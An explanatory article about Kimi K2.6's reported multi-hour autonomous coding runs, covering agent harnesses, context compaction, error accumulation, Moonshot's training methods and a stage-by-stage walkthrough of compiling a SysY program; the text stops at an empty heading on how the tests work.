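# Kimi K2.6's long autonomous coding runs and the SysY compiler demonstration

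## Kimi K2.6 and the long coding runs Moonshot reported

Kimi K2.6 is a large language model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on April 20, 2026. It takes in text, images and video and produces text, and Moonshot promoted it mainly for programming and other work that takes hours. Around the release, the company described four long jobs that the model had done without human help. In the best known, it took 10 hours to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. In two others it worked for 12 and 13 hours to make software run faster, and in the fourth it looked after computer systems for five days.

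Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, who knew each other from Tsinghua University, founded Moonshot in March 2023, according to the software vendor Miraflow. The company publishes its Kimi models as open weights, so anyone can download a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and run it on their own machines. The cloud company Cloudflare (2026) offered K2.6 to its customers on the day of release. K2.6 has the permissive MIT software license with one added condition. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K2.6" in their interface, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4*.

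The model is a mixture of experts, a design that lets it use only 32 billion of its roughly 1 trillion parameters for any one token (a word or piece of a word). The model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6*, lists 61 layers, all but one of them divided into 384 blocks called experts. For each token, a layer activates 8 of the 384, plus one shared expert that handles every token. Computing a token therefore takes about as much computation as it would in a model of 32 billion parameters, which matters in a run that generates tokens all night. However, all trillion parameters have to be loaded into memory. Moonshot stores them mostly at four bits each, which still comes to roughly 500 gigabytes, so only people with a data-center server can run the model.

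The context window, the most text the model can take in at once, is 262,144 tokens, or roughly 200,000 English words. (The model card's "256K" is the same number in units of 1,024.) The window has to hold the instructions, everything the model has read from files and commands, and its earlier output.

K2.6 has the same architecture as its predecessor, K2.5, so its improvements came from training, but Moonshot has not disclosed its training data or methods, as the online-teaching company DeepLearning.AI notes in *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*. In Moonshot's benchmark results, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 50.8 to 66.7. The score on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of changes to real software projects, rose from 50.7 to 58.6. Moonshot lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 57.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.4 on the same benchmark.

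After K2.6, Moonshot released Kimi K2.7 Code in June 2026 and the much larger Kimi K3 in July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model* (2026). Moonshot's current top model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained K3 that it unveiled on October 23, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company published the model's weights in early November.

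Moonshot stopped offering K2.6 to new API customers on October 31 and plans to retire it from the API at the end of December, according to TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models*. After that, people can still try to repeat the runs on their own hardware using the downloadable weights.

### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

A language model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or start a program on its own. To build software with one, developers connect it to other software that carries out each action the model chooses and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. Developers call this arrangement an agent.

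Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The surrounding software sends the model the request and a list of the available tools, with instructions for calling them. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as running the test suite. The software runs the tests, adds the error message to the end of the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model may then call a tool to view the file where the error occurred, another to replace a line in it, and another to run the tests again. The loop stops when the model replies that the job is finished or when the software reaches a limit on time, steps or text.

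That surrounding software is called the harness. It carries out the tool calls and determines what text the model receives next, and it can be simple. For its SWE-Bench tests, Moonshot adapted an existing harness, SWE-agent, and gave the model six tools: one to run commands, four to create, view, insert into and edit files, and one to submit the finished work. The tool for running commands covers most of what a programmer does at a keyboard, because compilers, test suites and profilers can all be started from the command line. For everyday use, Moonshot recommends its own harness, Kimi Code CLI. In its launch announcement, Moonshot did not name the harness it used for the long runs. This omission matters because an agent's results depend on the harness as well as the model.

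"Without human help" here means that nobody answers questions, corrects mistakes or tells the agent to keep going once the run starts. People still choose the task, write the opening instructions, and supply the machine and the tools.

### The four runs

Moonshot described three of the runs in its launch post, *Kimi K2.6*. The compiler claim comes instead from a separate technical document that the company gave to the news site VentureBeat, which reported it on April 21 in *Kimi K2.6 runs agents for days*.

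The compiler was for SysY, a small subset of the C language that Chinese universities use in teaching. The second job concerned inference, the work of running an already trained language model to generate text: K2.6 wrote an inference program in Zig, a programming language with relatively few users, and then sped it up on a Mac. In the third it reworked exchange-core, an open-source matching engine written in Java. (A matching engine pairs buy orders with sell orders on a trading venue.)

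| Run | Duration | Tool calls | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SysY compiler, written from scratch | 10 hours | not given | passed all 140 functional tests | *Kimi K2.6 runs agents for days* |
| Inference program in Zig | over 12 hours | over 4,000 | speed rose from about 15 to about 193 tokens per second | Moonshot AI |
| exchange-core trading engine | 13 hours | over 1,000 | over 4,000 lines changed; throughput more than doubled | Moonshot AI |
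| Operations agent | 5 days | not given | handled monitoring, incident response and system operations | Moonshot AI |

A run's length in hours is only a rough measure of how much the agent did. The Zig run averaged about one tool call every 11 seconds, and the exchange-core run about one every 47 seconds. A run's length includes the time the model spends generating text and the time the harness spends waiting for builds or speed measurements to finish, so a slow test suite lengthens a run without making the task harder.

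The table also doesn't show how often such runs succeed. An agent given the same task twice will usually approach it differently each time, because its tokens are picked partly at random. Moonshot accounted for this in its coding benchmarks by averaging every score over 10 independent runs. For each demonstration, however, it described a single run and did not state how many it had started. Thirteen hours of useful work on a trading engine is evidence that the model can do this, but somebody deciding whether to give it a similar job would also want to know about any failed attempts.

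### The five-day operations agent

The longest run lasted five days and was the least like the others. Moonshot's reinforcement-learning infrastructure team, which maintains systems for training models, put a K2.6 agent in charge of monitoring, incident response and system operations. Moonshot says the agent handled problems from the first alert to the fix and worked on several tasks at once. The company published the agent's worklog with sensitive details removed.

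Moonshot's launch post lists this run under "proactive agents" and the Zig and exchange-core runs under long-horizon coding. Proactive agents run in the background around the clock, keep schedules and act across several applications; Moonshot names OpenClaw and Hermes as examples. An agent on a compiler project works more or less continuously toward a finished product, while an operations agent is on call and may be busy for an hour after an alert, then have little to do until the next one. Five days of duty could therefore contain less work than 13 hours on exchange-core, or a good deal more. The operations run also has no pass mark like the compiler's 140 tests. A worklog records the alerts the agent handled, but a reader cannot easily tell from it which alerts the agent missed or which fixes a human engineer would have made differently.

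A mistake would also have done the most harm in this run. A bad change to a system in use can interrupt other people's work, whereas a bad edit to an unfinished compiler fails a test and the agent tries again. VentureBeat warns that long-running agents may fail with no clear way to undo their changes. Mark Lambert, chief product officer at the security company ArmorCode, told VentureBeat that such agents already change code and systems faster than most organizations can review them. His company sells products for that problem, but a rate of one tool call every few seconds supports his claim.

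### Three different figures of 4,000

Moonshot's launch post uses the number 4,000 for three different things, and writers have since confused them. The Zig run took more than 4,000 tool calls. The exchange-core run changed more than 4,000 lines of code, with just over 1,000 tool calls. Agent Swarm, a separate Moonshot system in which one model splits a task among many agents working in parallel, has a stated capacity of 4,000 "coordinated steps".

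Agent Swarm can run up to 300 sub-agents at once. With K2.5, the limits were 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps. A coordinating agent divides the task, creates a sub-agent for each part and combines their results. Each sub-agent keeps its own working notes and passes on only its main conclusions, so the coordinator's context window doesn't fill up. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the company trained only the coordinator and left the sub-agents unchanged. It rewarded the coordinator for a good final result and, early in training, also for real parallel work and completed subtasks. A coordinator tends to hand everything to one sub-agent without those extra rewards, but it can learn to create pointless subtasks if they are weighted too heavily.

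Moonshot measures the swarm's gain in "critical steps", which count only the slowest agent in each stage and are added up across stages. If a coordinator starts 100 searches together and the slowest takes 12 steps, that stage counts as 12. The company advertises the swarm as 4.5 times faster than a single agent, but the detailed claim is a reduction of 3 to 4.5 times in large-scale search. One of Moonshot's examples, looking up creators in 100 separate YouTube niches, is easy to divide into independent searches. Many programming jobs are harder to divide because one part has to exist before anyone can test the next. Moonshot does recommend the swarm for some programming, such as code review and changes that span many files, but it presented the Zig and exchange-core runs separately from the swarm.

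The 4,000 steps are a total for the whole swarm, an average of about 13 for each of the 300 sub-agents. The Decoder instead reported 4,000 steps per sub-agent, which would make 1.2 million. Moonshot added to the confusion, because its help page for the swarm also describes the "up to 4,000 steps" as "more than 4,000 tool calls in a single task", nearly the same words it uses for the Zig run. Steps and tool calls aren't necessarily the same, since an agent can make several calls in one step or none.

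Some accounts also associate the runs with the wrong programming languages. The Decoder linked the 4,000 calls and twelve hours to work "in languages like Rust, Go, and Python". SGLang's *Kimi-K2.6*, a guide for users of SGLang, a program for running language models, lists the same three languages next to the 13 hours and 4,000 changed lines of exchange-core. The 4,000-call run, which involved an inference program, was in Zig, and exchange-core is a Java project. The list comes from an earlier sentence in Moonshot's launch post about the languages in which K2.6 performs reliably on long coding tasks. The post does not describe a long run in any of the three.

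## How a coding agent works for twelve hours without a person

A coding agent works for twelve hours the same way it works for a few minutes, by repeating a loop of replies and tool calls until something stops it. Over twelve hours, though, the conversation outgrows the context window, and even a rare kind of mistake has thousands of chances to happen.

### One write-compile-test-fix cycle

Suppose the task is to write a compiler. The harness first sends the model a message containing the instructions, descriptions of the tools and the location of a folder of tests. The model writes out its reasoning about what to do, then makes a tool call to create a file containing the parser, the part of a compiler that works out the structure of the source code. The harness writes the file and returns a line of confirmation.

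Next, the model calls the command tool to build the program. The build fails with an error on a line that passes text to a function expecting a number. The model replaces the line and builds again, and the build succeeds. Then it runs a test program that should print 14, the value of 2 + 3 × 4, but the compiled program prints 20. The model reasons that the parser must be adding before it multiplies. It views that part of the file, edits it, rebuilds and reruns the test, which now passes. Finally, it runs all the other tests, because a change to the parser can break programs that used to work.

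A cycle of ten tool calls takes just under two minutes at the average pace of Moonshot's Zig run, and a run of 4,000 calls has room for 400 such cycles. The model didn't have to write a correct parser on the first attempt, because it could use the error message and the wrong answer to work out what to fix.

Moonshot AI's *Thinking Models*, a guide for developers, includes working code that runs K2.6 in a loop. Each reply can contain reasoning, text for the user and one or more tool calls. If a reply contains no tool call, the program treats it as the final answer and stops. It also stops after 10 rounds to prevent an endless loop, so a run with thousands of tool calls would need a much higher limit.

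Neither stopping rule checks the work. If the model stops calling tools while 30 tests still fail, the loop still ends. The designer of a long run can have the harness run the tests when the agent stops and send it back to work if any fail. Moonshot's launch post doesn't give the opening instructions or the stopping rule for its long coding runs.

### Why the history does not fit

A model keeps no state between calls, so the harness sends it the conversation so far each time, and every reply and result makes that conversation longer. Fitting a record of 4,000 tool calls into K2.6's window of 262,144 tokens would leave about 65 tokens, or roughly 50 words, for the reasoning, call and output of each. A single compiler error can be longer than that.

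A more realistic average might be 1,000 tokens per call. Moonshot hasn't published the average, but its guide recommends allowing at least 16,000 tokens for a single reply, so 1,000 is not a high estimate. At that rate, the window would be full after 262 calls, about 47 minutes into the Zig run. The whole run would produce 4 million tokens, enough to fill the window 15 times. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a window of one million tokens for K2.6's successor, which this run would still fill about four times.

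A long history also takes more computation to process. The harness sends the entire conversation with each call, so if the window is half full on average, 4,000 calls add up to about 524 million tokens of input. Servers avoid most of that work by caching intermediate results and reusing them when the next request begins with exactly the same text. According to a reply in *Cached tokens drop when tool has interleaved thinking*, a discussion on Moonshot's user forum, the text must match byte for byte for K2.5, including the model's earlier reasoning. If a harness changes something early in the conversation, the server has to reprocess everything after it. That is a reason to leave the history unchanged for as long as possible and then shorten it a lot at once.

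Even with caching, a long context adds computation, because the model still has to relate each new token to the earlier ones. It does this with components called attention heads. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot chose 64 heads instead of 128 to limit this computation. With 128,000 tokens in the context, doubling the heads would have increased the computation by 83% for only a small gain in quality.

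### Context compaction

When the context window is nearly full, the harness has to free up space, usually by deleting old material or replacing it with a summary. Developers call this context compaction.

Kimi Code CLI, the harness Moonshot recommends for K2.6, automatically compresses the message history when the conversation nears the context window limit, according to Moonshot AI's *Sessions and context*. A user can also type `/compact` and add a hint about what to keep, such as the discussion of database migrations. The model then writes a summary that replaces the original conversation, according to another Moonshot AI guide to the tool. The manual command works only while the agent is idle, so an unattended run relies on automatic compression, with nobody there to point out what matters. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a similar coding tool, reserves part of the window as a buffer that triggers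 automatic compression.

After a compaction, the agent depends on the summary. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) includes a template for a careful one, with places for the original goal, the finished actions and their decisive results, the work in progress and the most important next action. A separate heading covers failures, with the exact error and the condition for recovering from it. The finished code usually doesn't show what the agent tried and abandoned. If the summary omits, for example, why a faster way of storing variables crashed the compiler, the agent may well spend another hour finding out.

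Developers disagree about what to delete first. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, can either summarize the history or edit it by removing the reasoning from older turns, then tool results. Moonshot did the reverse when it tested K2.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Once the conversation passed a certain length, the harness kept all the reasoning but only the latest round of tool messages, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Moonshot's order seems better for coding, since an agent can reopen a file or rerun a test but can't recover a chain of thought. Summaries may not be worth the trouble. Simply masking old tool output is as efficient as having a model summarize it, according to the title of *The complexity trap*, a 2025 workshop paper cited in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026).

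Moonshot's best evidence that history management matters comes from web search. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, K2.5 scored 60.6% when it had to finish within one context window and 74.9% when the harness discarded the whole history each time the conversation reached a limit. Agent Swarm, which gives every sub-agent its own window, reached 78.4%. The Kimi Team concedes that discarding or summarizing history often loses intermediate reasoning.

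For K2.6, Moonshot AI used different rules on three search benchmarks. It again discarded everything on BrowseComp, and on WideSearch it kept only the latest round of tool messages. On DeepSearchQA it removed nothing and counted any task that overflowed the context window as failed. Moonshot doesn't describe a rule for the long coding runs, and the search rules may not have applied to them. A coding agent that loses its history has to understand its half-finished program as well as the task, whereas a search agent can start again from the question.

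### Files, notes and version control

Compaction removes text from the context window but leaves the files on disk unchanged. The unfinished program records most of the work, and the agent can reopen any part of it. An agent can also keep a notes file with its plan, its design decisions and the ideas that failed.

With a version control program such as Git, the agent can save snapshots of the whole project, each with a short message, and later compare the current files with any earlier snapshot or restore it. After a compaction, the agent can find out where it was by reading its notes and recent snapshot messages, which takes perhaps a few thousand tokens. If it saves a snapshot only when the tests pass, it always has a working version to return to.

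Kimi Code separately stores a log of each session's events on disk, so a user can close the terminal and resume the session later, or export the session as a ZIP file. With a log from one of the long runs, an outsider could count the compactions, see which attempts failed and check whether a person had stepped in.

### K2.6's option to preserve reasoning

Moonshot treats the model's reasoning differently from the rest of the conversation. A turn runs from a user's message to the final answer, and within a turn developers should send all the earlier reasoning back with each request. By default, K2.6 ignores reasoning from previous turns, which saves tokens. Developers can choose to keep all of it, an option K2.5 didn't offer.

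Moonshot AI's model card illustrates the option with a toy example. The model generates five numbers in its reasoning and gives the user three of them. The user then asks for the other two, which appear only in that earlier reasoning. In a coding project, the missing information might be the reason for a design choice, which the agent never recorded in the code.

A twelve-hour run that follows from a single instruction is one long turn, so the setting makes no difference until something interrupts it. The setting matters if the harness sends test results, or a request to continue, as new user messages. Moonshot says preserved reasoning improves performance in coding agents. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, reported that users of its M2 model often failed to return the earlier reasoning, partly because a widely used programming interface had no way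 to pass it back. MiniMax considers that reasoning important for planning and self-correction in long jobs.

Some of K2.6's improvement over K2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 may come from the test setup. K2.6 scored 66.7 with preserved reasoning, against 50.8 for K2.5. But in the K2.5 report, Moonshot had measured the same 50.8 with reasoning switched off, because the company's way of managing reasoning didn't work with the benchmark's harness. Reasoning doesn't always help, though, since K2.5 got its best SWE-Bench scores without it.

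### How errors accumulate

If each tool call has an independent 0.1% chance of a fatal error, one that ruins the final result, the chance of getting through *n* calls without one is 0.999 to the power *n*. That is about 90% for 100 calls, 37% for 1,000 and 1.8% for 4,000. On these assumptions, the agent would almost never finish the Zig run successfully.

But most programming errors aren't fatal, because a test exposes them and the agent can undo the edit. If *p* is the chance of an error per call and *c* is the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs, the chance of a clean result after *n* calls becomes (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

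| Chance of an error per call | Share caught and repaired | Chance that 4,000 calls leave no error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 96% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 82% |

The agent in the last row makes 50 times as many mistakes as the one in the first row, but it is far more likely to finish with correct code. For a long run, good tests can therefore matter more than a model that makes few mistakes. The errors that matter are the ones no test detects. A compiler can pass every test and still mistranslate a kind of program that the tests don't include, and a program can run faster because it has started skipping necessary work. Some errors also can't be undone with Git, which can restore a source file but not a deleted database or a sent email.

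The table is not a forecast. Many calls only display a file and can't damage anything, so the calculation is too pessimistic. But real errors aren't independent. If the agent misunderstands the task in the first hour, it may spend hundreds of calls building on the mistake, and each call can look successful.

Compaction can cause errors when a summary drops a requirement or records a guess as a fact. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) cites an empirical study of "execution instability" under context compression. It also cites TRAJDEBUG, a method for tracing errors through long runs to find the critical ones.

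Some developers would rather use a larger window to avoid the problem. In *From Thinking to Doing*, a 2026 talk for the electronics company Xiaomi, Zhang argued that stability over long runs "requires architectural guarantees". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 models use a form of attention that shrinks the stored context about sevenfold and makes a million-token window possible. Zhang reported coherent work over nearly 2,000 tool calls. If Moonshot's account is right, K2.6 made more than twice as many in the Zig run with about a quarter of the window, so a very large window is useful but not necessary.

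### How Moonshot trains models for long tool use

Moonshot described its training methods in the technical reports for K2 (July 2025) and K2.5 (February 2026). According to *Kimi K2*, the Kimi Team first needed examples of agents using tools, which are rare in ordinary text. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones for fields such as financial trading and robot control. It then created thousands of agents with different sets of these tools and different instructions, and gave them tasks with written criteria for success.

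Most of this practice was simulated. Language models simulated the users, and a simulator replaced the tools. The simulator tracked what each call had changed and sometimes returned a failure, so the examples included recovering from failures. Another model judged the attempts, and the team trained only on those that met the criteria. For programming, the team also used sandboxes, which are isolated environments that run real code, and measured success by results such as the share of tests passed.

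The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through trial and error. The team turned GitHub issues and code changes into exercises with automated tests, and ran them on a system that supported over 10,000 sandboxes at once. The model attempts each exercise several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If three out of ten attempts pass, the average score is 0.3, so a passing attempt counts as +0.7 and a failing one as −0.3. Long tasks are harder to learn from because a score for the final result doesn't show which of a hundred tool calls caused a failure.

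Long attempts also slow training, because the whole system can end up waiting for a few of them. Moonshot addressed this by pausing unfinished attempts and resuming them in the next round. By K2.5, its framework could manage up to 100,000 agent tasks at once. The team had also found that keeping training stable on long tool-use tasks made it essential to ignore, in the training step, tokens whose probability has shifted too far since the model generated them. K2.5's initial training included more code from whole repositories, along with issues, code reviews and histories of past changes.

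Moonshot also trains its models to be brief. For K2, it cut off and penalized answers that exceeded a token limit. The team later found that models trained under strict limits didn't make good use of extra tokens on harder problems, so it began alternating between training phases with and without a limit. In a test on K2 Thinking, this reduced output by 25 to 30% with almost no loss of performance. Shorter reasoning helps during long runs because the context window fills more slowly.

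K2.6 itself is less well documented. Kili Technology (2026), a data-labeling company, found that Moonshot had published no technical report for it by April 22, two days after the release. NVIDIA's references for the model include a "Kimi K2.6 Technical Report", but this is the K2.5 report. Moonshot doesn't appear to have published a K2.6 report since, although it did publish a 47-page report for K3 (codepointer, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*). The K2 and K2.5 methods are probably a good guide to how Moonshot trained K2.6, but they don't show what it changed to make longer runs possible.

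### Hours and tool calls as measures of ability

The Zig run's 12 hours work out to about 11 seconds per call, and much of the total depends on the equipment. If the model generates 500 tokens per call, generation takes 10 seconds at 50 tokens per second and 5 seconds at 100. Over 4,000 calls, the faster server would save more than five and a half hours, although the agent would do the same work. Likewise, an agent that runs a one-minute test suite 400 times spends almost seven hours waiting for it.

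A better model may also need less time. LabIndex's *kimi k2.7 code* reports that K2.6's coding-focused successor uses about 30% fewer reasoning tokens. If it finished the same job faster, its run would look less impressive when judged by length. Xiaomi's model completed a SysY compiler in 4.3 hours, compared with K2.6's 10. The shorter time doesn't suggest that Xiaomi's agent is less capable of working alone, but we also can't conclude that the model is better without knowing the hardware and the exact tasks.

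Counting tool calls removes the effect of server speed but has other problems. An agent can run 20 commands in one call by putting them in a script, or make 20 separate calls. An agent that keeps repeating a failing command will have a higher count than one that reads the error message.

The call count is more informative about memory, because unless the calls in the Zig run were extremely short, the agent must have lost most of its history several times and still kept making progress. The time a skilled programmer would need for the same job would be a better guide to its difficulty, but Moonshot's launch post doesn't give that figure for the long coding runs.

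## What SysY is and what its compiler must do

SysY is based on a subset of C, so a C programmer can read it without instruction. A SysY compiler goes through the same stages as a compiler for a full language, but each stage has much less to handle.

### The language

*SysY 语言定义(2022 版)* (2022), the official language definition, defines a program as a single file with a `main` function that takes no arguments and returns an integer. SysY has two number types, 32-bit integers (`int`) and 32-bit floating-point numbers (`float`), plus arrays of either type with one or more dimensions. Functions can take numbers and arrays, and return a number or nothing. For control flow, the language has `if`, `else`, `while`, `break`, `continue` and `return`.

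SysY lacks most of the rest of C, including structures, characters, strings, `for` loops, `switch` and general pointers. Functions receive arrays as addresses, as in C, so they can change the original. Ding notes in *SysY Compiler*, a 2021 student project, that programmers can mimic other pointers with an array and an offset. Comparisons are legal only inside conditions, so `x = a < b;` is an error. A program can't declare a function before defining it, so a function can call itself but two functions can't call each other.

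The 2020 version had only integers, and the 2022 version added `float`. Processors usually keep floating-point numbers in separate registers and have separate instructions for them, so the later stages of the compiler need a second set of rules. The compiler also has to convert between the types automatically, as in `int i = 4.0;`, where it drops any fraction.

SysY has no built-in way to read or print anything, so programs call functions from a runtime library, a file of ready-made machine code. For example, `getint` reads an integer and `putint` prints one. Some library functions take a string, which the compiler must pass correctly even though SysY has no string type.

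### The competition and the Peking University course

SysY is the language of a national compiler competition for Chinese undergraduates. Chen's *Encouraging Compiler Optimization Practice for Undergraduate Students through Competition* reports that traditional courses emphasized analyzing source code and rarely covered generating or optimizing machine code. The organizers wanted universities to teach more about the generation and optimization of machine code.

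The charter of 全国大学生计算机系统能力大赛 (2020), the wider computer-systems contest, allowed teams of up to four students from the same university, with up to two advisers. Registration closed on May 30, and teams had to submit their compilers by August 5, just over nine weeks later. The finals in August consisted of performance tests, a presentation and questions from judges. The winning team received 50,000 yuan.

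Although SysY leaves out most of C, only 21 of the 72 teams (29%) in that year's competition produced a compiler that passed every functional test, Chen reports. Twelve of those 21 compilers also produced programs that ran significantly faster than those compiled by GCC, a widely used C compiler, with its optimizations switched off. On the 10 performance tests, the top three teams beat GCC at `-O2`, a common optimization setting for finished software.

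The 2020 compilers had to generate code for the Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer with an ARM processor. Other projects have used different targets. *SysY2022 ARMv7 Compiler* generates 32-bit ARM code, and *NUDT-Compiler*, written for the 2024 contest, generates code for RISC-V, an open processor design.

SysYc, a competition compiler that generates RISC-V code, has about 15,000 lines of Rust, according to INSC's *A Brief Analysis of Software Analysis Implementation in Compiler Optimizations*. Its developers report that it beat GCC's higher `-O3` setting on the test set. A compiler that only has to be correct would probably be much shorter, since it could leave out most optimizations.

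Peking University also uses SysY in its compiler course, where students write a compiler in C, C++ or Rust that generates RISC-V code. The course's tutorial and tools are free and open source, according to *PKU Compilers*, a self-study guide on csdiy.wiki. Students design most of the compiler themselves. The finished compiler can handle a program that draws the Mandelbrot set and a Lisp interpreter that can run another Lisp interpreter. Xiaomi, which gave the project to its own model, estimates that a Peking University computer science student typically needs several weeks for the project.

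### One program through every stage

This SysY program adds up four numbers and returns the total, 9:

```c
int a[4] = {3, 1, 4, 1};

int main() {
  int i = 0;
  int sum = 0;
  while (i < 4) {
    sum = sum + a[i];
    i = i + 1;
  }
  return sum;
}
```

The compiler starts with lexical analysis, which divides the text into words and symbols and discards spaces and comments. Compiler writers call these pieces tokens, but they have nothing to do with a language model's tokens. The line that adds to `sum` becomes nine of them:

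```
name:sum  =  name:sum  +  name:a  [  name:i  ]  ;
```

Next, the parser works out how the tokens fit together, using the grammar in the language definition. It produces a tree:

```
assign
├─ variable: sum
└─ add
   ├─ variable: sum
   └─ array element
      ├─ array: a
      └─ index: variable i
```

The grammar also determines the order of operations. It defines a sum as a series of products, so in `2 + 3 * 4` the parser has to group `3 * 4` before adding the 2.

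Semantic analysis looks for the many programs that fit the grammar but are still illegal. Here the compiler checks that `sum`, `a` and `i` have been declared, that `sum` isn't a constant, and that `a`, a one-dimensional array, is used with one index. `a = a + 1;` would parse but fail at this stage. The compiler also records the type of each expression. If `a` held floating-point numbers, the compiler would add one conversion to turn `sum` into a `float` before the addition and another to convert the result back.

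The compiler then translates the tree into an intermediate representation (IR), a simpler language between source code and machine instructions. Peking University designed one called Koopa IR for its courses, according to Docs.rs' *koopa 0.0.3*. A direct translation of the example looks like this:

```
global @a = alloc [i32, 4], {3, 1, 4, 1}

fun @main(): i32 {
%entry:
  @i = alloc i32
  @sum = alloc i32
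  store 0, @i
  store 0, @sum
  jump %loop

%loop:
  %0 = load @i
  %1 = lt %0, 4
  br %1, %body, %end

%body:
  %2 = load @sum
  %3 = load @i
  %4 = getelemptr @a, %3
  %5 = load %4
  %6 = add %2, %5
  store %6, @sum
  %7 = load @i
  %8 = add %7, 1
  store %8, @i
  jump %loop

%end:
  %9 = load @sum
  ret %9
}
```

The `while` loop has become three labeled blocks with jumps between them. `lt` tests whether one number is less than another, and `br` jumps to its first target block if so and to its second if not. `getelemptr` calculates the address of an array element. The variables `i` and `sum` are in memory, so the program loads them before each use and stores them after each change.

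This code is correct but slow. Each pass through the loop reads or writes memory seven times, and only one of those accesses, the one that fetches `a[i]`, is necessary. A standard optimization removes the others by turning the two variables into values that the blocks hand to one another:

```
%entry:
  jump %loop(0, 0)

%loop(%i: i32, %sum: i32):
  %0 = lt %i, 4
  br %0, %body, %end

%body:
  %1 = getelemptr @a, %i
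  %2 = load %1
  %3 = add %sum, %2
  %4 = add %i, 1
  jump %loop(%4, %3)

%end:
  ret %sum
```

Over the whole run, memory accesses fall from 32 to 4. Koopa IR suits this kind of change because it uses static single assignment form, as Docs.rs' *koopa 0.0.5* explains. In that form, each name gets its value in exactly one place in the code, so the compiler can easily find where a value came from. SysY also helps because it has no way to take the address of a single number. Another part of the program therefore can't hold a pointer to a local variable like `sum` and change it unexpectedly, as it might in C, so the variable is always safe to move out of memory.

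The IR can use any number of names, but a RISC-V processor has only 32 integer registers, and some have fixed purposes. During register allocation, the compiler decides where to keep each value. Two values can share a register if the program never needs both at once. If there are too many values, the compiler stores some in memory. The example needs only five registers: `t0` for `i`, `t1` for `sum`, `t2` for the address of the array, `t3` for the constant 4 and `t4` for temporary results.

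Finally, the compiler writes the assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions. Leaving out the lines that place the array in memory, it could be:

```
main:
  la   t2, a          # address of the array
  li   t0, 0          # i = 0
  li   t1, 0          # sum = 0
  li   t3, 4
loop:
  bge  t0, t3, end    # leave the loop if i >= 4
  slli t4, t0, 2      # i * 4, since an int takes 4 bytes
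  add  t4, t2, t4     # address of a[i]
  lw   t4, 0(t4)      # load a[i]
  add  t1, t1, t4     # add it to sum
  addi t0, t0, 1      # i = i + 1
  j    loop
end:
  mv   a0, t1         # return sum
  ret
```

The compiler has merged the comparison and the branch into a single instruction, `bge`. A more aggressive optimizing compiler could detect that the program always returns 9 and replace the whole loop with an instruction that returns that value.

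### Which parts are hard

Lexical analysis and parsing are routine. Programmers can write a grammar and have a tool generate the parser from it, as *SysY2022 ARMv7 Compiler* does with Flex and Bison. *编译授课笔记* (徐, 2026), a textbook for a compiler course at Fudan University, gives parsing less space because the techniques are mature, and gives more to the analysis and optimization of intermediate code, which is still developing. A straightforward translation of loops and arithmetic into intermediate code is also routine.

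Array initializers are tricky to compile because SysY lets the programmer leave out some of the inner braces and values. For an array `a[3][2]`, which has three rows of two numbers, the definition gives `{1,2,{3},5}` as a legal initializer. The 1 and 2 fill the first row. The inner braces hold the second row, which gets a 3 and then a 0 to fill the gap. The 5 starts the third row, which also ends with a 0. The correct contents are 1, 2, 3, 0, 5, 0, but a compiler that ignored the inner braces would produce 1, 2, 3, 5, 0, 0. That compiler would still handle `{1,2,3,4,5,6}` and `{{1,2},{3,4},{5,6}}` correctly, so its author might not notice the mistake for a long time.

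Function calls are similarly easy to get wrong. On RISC-V, the first eight integer arguments go in registers and any others go in memory, on the stack. The calling function and the called function must use the same stack locations. If the compiler gets this wrong, functions with eight or fewer integer arguments still work, but the ninth argument has the wrong value. Nested calls can also go wrong. In `f(1, g(2))`, a faulty compiler might put the 1 in the first argument register and then overwrite it with the 2 for `g`.

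Large local arrays can break code that works for small ones. A RISC-V load instruction can reach only 2,047 bytes past the address in a register. An array of 1,000 integers takes up 4,000 bytes, so the compiler must generate extra instructions to access variables beyond it.

Optimizations are riskier still, because each one rewrites code that was already correct. Processors divide slowly, so compilers often replace division by 2 with a shift, which moves all the bits of a number one place to the right. For 7, both methods give 3. But SysY, like C, rounds division toward zero, so −7 / 2 is −3, while the shift gives −4. The compiler has to add a correction for negative numbers. Otherwise it silently produces an incorrect program, which programmers call a miscompilation.

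Arrays make it hard to know which changes are safe. Suppose a function takes two arrays, `x` and `y`, and its loop reads `x[0]` and writes to `y[i]`. Reading `x[0]` once, before the loop, would be faster. But a caller can pass the same array twice, and then the write to `y[0]` changes `x[0]`. The compiler has to prove that this never happens or leave the read inside the loop.

Some competition teams went much further than this. Chen mentions multithreading, which splits work among processor cores, and SIMD instructions, which operate on several numbers at once. *NUDT-Compiler* also runs loops in parallel. In each case the compiler must establish that no pass through a loop depends on the result of another, or at least that it can combine the results correctly, as with a sum.

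### How the tests work

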